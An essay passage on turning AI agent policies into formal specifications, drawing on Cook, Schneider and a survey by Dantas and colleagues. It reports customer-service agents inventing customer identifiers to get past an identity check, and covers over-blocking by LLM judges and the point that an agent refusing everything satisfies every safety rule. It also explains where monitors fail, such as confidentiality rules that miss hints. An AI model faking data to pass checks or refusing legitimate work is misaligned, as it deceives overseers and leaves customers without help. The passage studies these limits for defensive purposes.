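Access policies are the least exposed of the six cases because they are already written in a formal language and AWS's own software decides each request.

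### What resists formal statement

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that he works on questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether a two-family building needs sprinklers or whether a payment violates a tax strategy. He finds it harder to see how to decide matters of taste, such as whether a poem is good, but he thinks the boundary between the two is unclear and that statistical methods may help near it.

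In All Things Distributed, he also contrasts poetry with banking, but there his point is that mistakes in banking have serious consequences. Some high-stakes decisions still can't be settled by a formula. For example, if an elderly customer wants to send their savings to someone they met online last month, the bank can't use a formula to determine whether that person is a fraud.

Tone is hard to formalize because it has no natural field in a tool call or a policy model. A designer can add a variable called *polite*, but then a person or a language model has to judge whether each message is polite. The logic that uses the variable is still exact, but its result depends on that subjective judgment.

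Ray's experiments show that relying on such judgements when a miss is serious can mean blocking many harmless instructions. They used 132 short instructions, 35 of them from attackers, and set each judge's threshold to keep the miss rate below a target. With a target of 5%, the procedure blocked every instruction with all 23 judges. We can learn little about the judges from this, because each threshold was based on only about 17 attacks, too few to certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect judge. With a target of 10%, Google's small Gemma-2-9B model blocked 78% of the harmless instructions, again partly because of the small sample.

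Helpfulness is also difficult to check because safety rules don't require it. Schneider observes that forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety rule. A company can require specific helpful acts, such as answering each request, but a customer can receive an answer and still get no help. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. An agent that is safe only because it refuses everything would score low on this measure, but somebody still has to define what counts as completing a task.

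Good judgement often means recognizing a case that the rule's author didn't foresee. For example, a shop assistant might give a refund on day 31 because the customer had spent the previous week in hospital. Nobody can list every such reason in advance, but a rule can let a person decide, as the *approved* field does for large refunds. The check can then confirm that a manager approved the exception, but not whether the approval was justified.

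Some rules are hard to translate into logic because people disagree about what they mean. Cook's example in All Things Distributed is copyright law that defines protected works as an author's own intellectual creation but also protects works that require no creative human input. He told Software Engineering Daily that building codes from different years often conflict too, and that now is a good time to find such conflicts and settle them fairly. A solver can help find them, but only someone with authority over the rules can settle them. Sometimes a clause is vague because its drafters couldn't agree on anything more precise, and a company that turns it into a formula has to choose one side's reading.

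### Confidentiality and availability as formulas

Cook wants companies to define confidentiality, availability and similar goals in temporal logic. He argued to Software Engineering Daily that a person responsible for a thousand agents can't read everything they produce without missing things. With a written definition, software could check an agent's commands or programs before they run. People could look at examples of what the definition allows, replay old actions under a revised version, copy definitions from other companies and show them to auditors.

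Schneider's results complicate this plan. Availability is easy to write as "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a response", but no monitor can enforce it. Strict confidentiality, or noninterference, is harder to write because it compares runs, while a formula in linear temporal logic applies to one run at a time. A company could write a substitute, such as "account data never appears in a message to the investment wing", which would catch a copied balance but miss a recommendation that hints at the balance.

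Cook's plan avoids part of this problem by checking programs before they run. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to such an analysis, which can consider all of a program's possible runs. The analysis works best for agents that write a whole program or plan first, as CaMeL's planner does. There is much less to analyze in advance when an agent chooses each step after seeing the last result.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues suggests that writing the formulas is the weakest point. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid planning problems 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a separate test on temporal logic, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when people could clarify what they meant. Newer models probably do better, and planning problems differ from company policies. But better models won't remove one difficulty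 the survey identifies. In a new field, nobody has an independently correct formula to compare the translation with.

Scale is another difficulty. The verified systems in the survey handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas long software tasks can require more than 100. Checking several agents together is PSPACE-complete in the worst case. Zelkova's wildcard problem is too, and it is usually easy in practice, but agents' plans may be harder to check because they may be less regular than access policies.

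In one surveyed study of customer-service agents, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They kept inventing customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues conclude that blocking individual actions isn't enough. However, the study used only two open-weight models, and Reddy and colleagues found that blocking forbidden changes raised success on airline tasks. Agent-C, also in the survey, makes the model generate a compliant call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

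Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their survey's nine main findings as "very low", mostly because each rests on one or two narrow studies. When three of the team repeated the search, they found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed and agreed that three of the 38 it included didn't meet its criteria.

They also raise the political objection that whoever writes the specification decides what the agent may do. A specification based on a company's policy may protect the company at its customers' expense, and a certificate of compliance may lead customers to expect more protection than it offers. Cook answers that a committee, a family or a whole society should agree on the definitions. Dantas and colleagues recommend public libraries of specifications with named authors and version histories. The shop's customers could use such a library to check at least whether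 its rule guarantees them a refund or only limits when they can get one.
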